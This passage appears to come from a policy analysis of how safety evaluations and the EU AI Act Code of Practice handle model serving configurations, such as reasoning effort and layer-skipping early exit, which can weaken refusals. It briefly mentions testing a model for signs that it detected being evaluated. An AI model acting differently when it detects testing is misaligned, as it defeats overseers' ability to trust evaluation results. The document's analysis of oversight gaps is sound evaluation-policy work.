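A model's version name doesn't identify the configuration being served. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them two configurations of the same model. They differ in their safeguards. Anthropic inferred the earlier Fable 5's level of alignment from tests of Mythos 5 because the two share an underlying model. That inference is reasonable if both versions run the same computation, but it would not extend to a version that skips layers or rounds its cache, even with identical weights.

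OpenAI distinguishes some versions by how much they reason. For example, its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking under separate names. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to serving settings.

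Testers do sometimes state the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before answering. In the change log of its June 2026 system card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on a business simulation. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra at high effort for signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date of each card, such as 13 October 2026 for the latest update on Gemini 4 Argon.

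Readers cannot tell from these names, effort levels or dates which depth, cache format or numerical precision the safety tests used, or whether the live service still uses the same settings.

Independent testers also mostly report results by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how well safeguards withstand attacks, publishes one report for each of 78 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the firm's Safety Index on 1 December 2026. For the index, the firm tests closed models through their developers' endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers.

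The Safety Index distinguishes between configurations only to a limited extent. Its result for a closed model applies to the developer's live service at the time of the test, but its result for an open model applies to Artificial Analysis' local copy, not the versions that other companies host. The firm's accuracy index covers 26 endpoints for GLM-5.3 alone, and a single local safety test can't represent them all. Adding harmful requests and matched harmless ones to the accuracy index would make it possible to compare the endpoints' safety directly.

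The Safety Index combines the rate of refusing harmful requests and the rate of answering harmless ones into one score, with more weight on refusals. Like the refusal gap, this score can hide a drop in refusals, so comparing configurations would require both rates.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The main formal duties here come from the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the Code's release to 10 July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later.

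Several provisions of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, are relevant to early exit, although the chapter does not name it. Signatories recognise that risk assessment should consider "the computing resources available at inference time", because these can affect how well safety measures work. Their tests must match the context in which they expect people to use the model. They must also describe the versions on the market, including how their risks and safeguards differ. The definition of "model" includes widely used versions, which could cover a popular fast version.

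The examples in the Code mostly concern extra computation. Under the Code, signatories should adapt the amount of computation in tests so that they don't underestimate what a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible token limits in cyber tests as one such adaptation. The Code also gives an increase in inference computation as an example of a change that may require an updated risk report, but it doesn't mention a decrease.

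This emphasis makes sense for dangerous abilities, which usually grow with computation, but refusals can fail when the model computes less. The general wording still covers such failures, because a signatory must update its report if the model's "propensities" change enough to undermine the argument that its risks are acceptable. A large loss of refusals could be such a change, though it might not be if the shortened model had also become too weak to give dangerous help.

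The Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed could create a more serious gap. Such a model can avoid some requirements, including independent outside testing. One condition is that it scores no higher than the assessed model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. An early-exit version would often meet this condition, since skipping layers tends to lower those scores.

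Another condition is that no known differences in behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. That should exclude a version known to have lost its refusals, but a developer who had measured only its capabilities might not know of the loss. To apply the exemption safely, the developer would also need to compare refusals.

The Code also leaves out most of the companies that host open models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. A small company that adds early exit to an open 8-billion-parameter model would probably not be among them, although much of the evidence that layer skipping can weaken refusals comes from models of that size.
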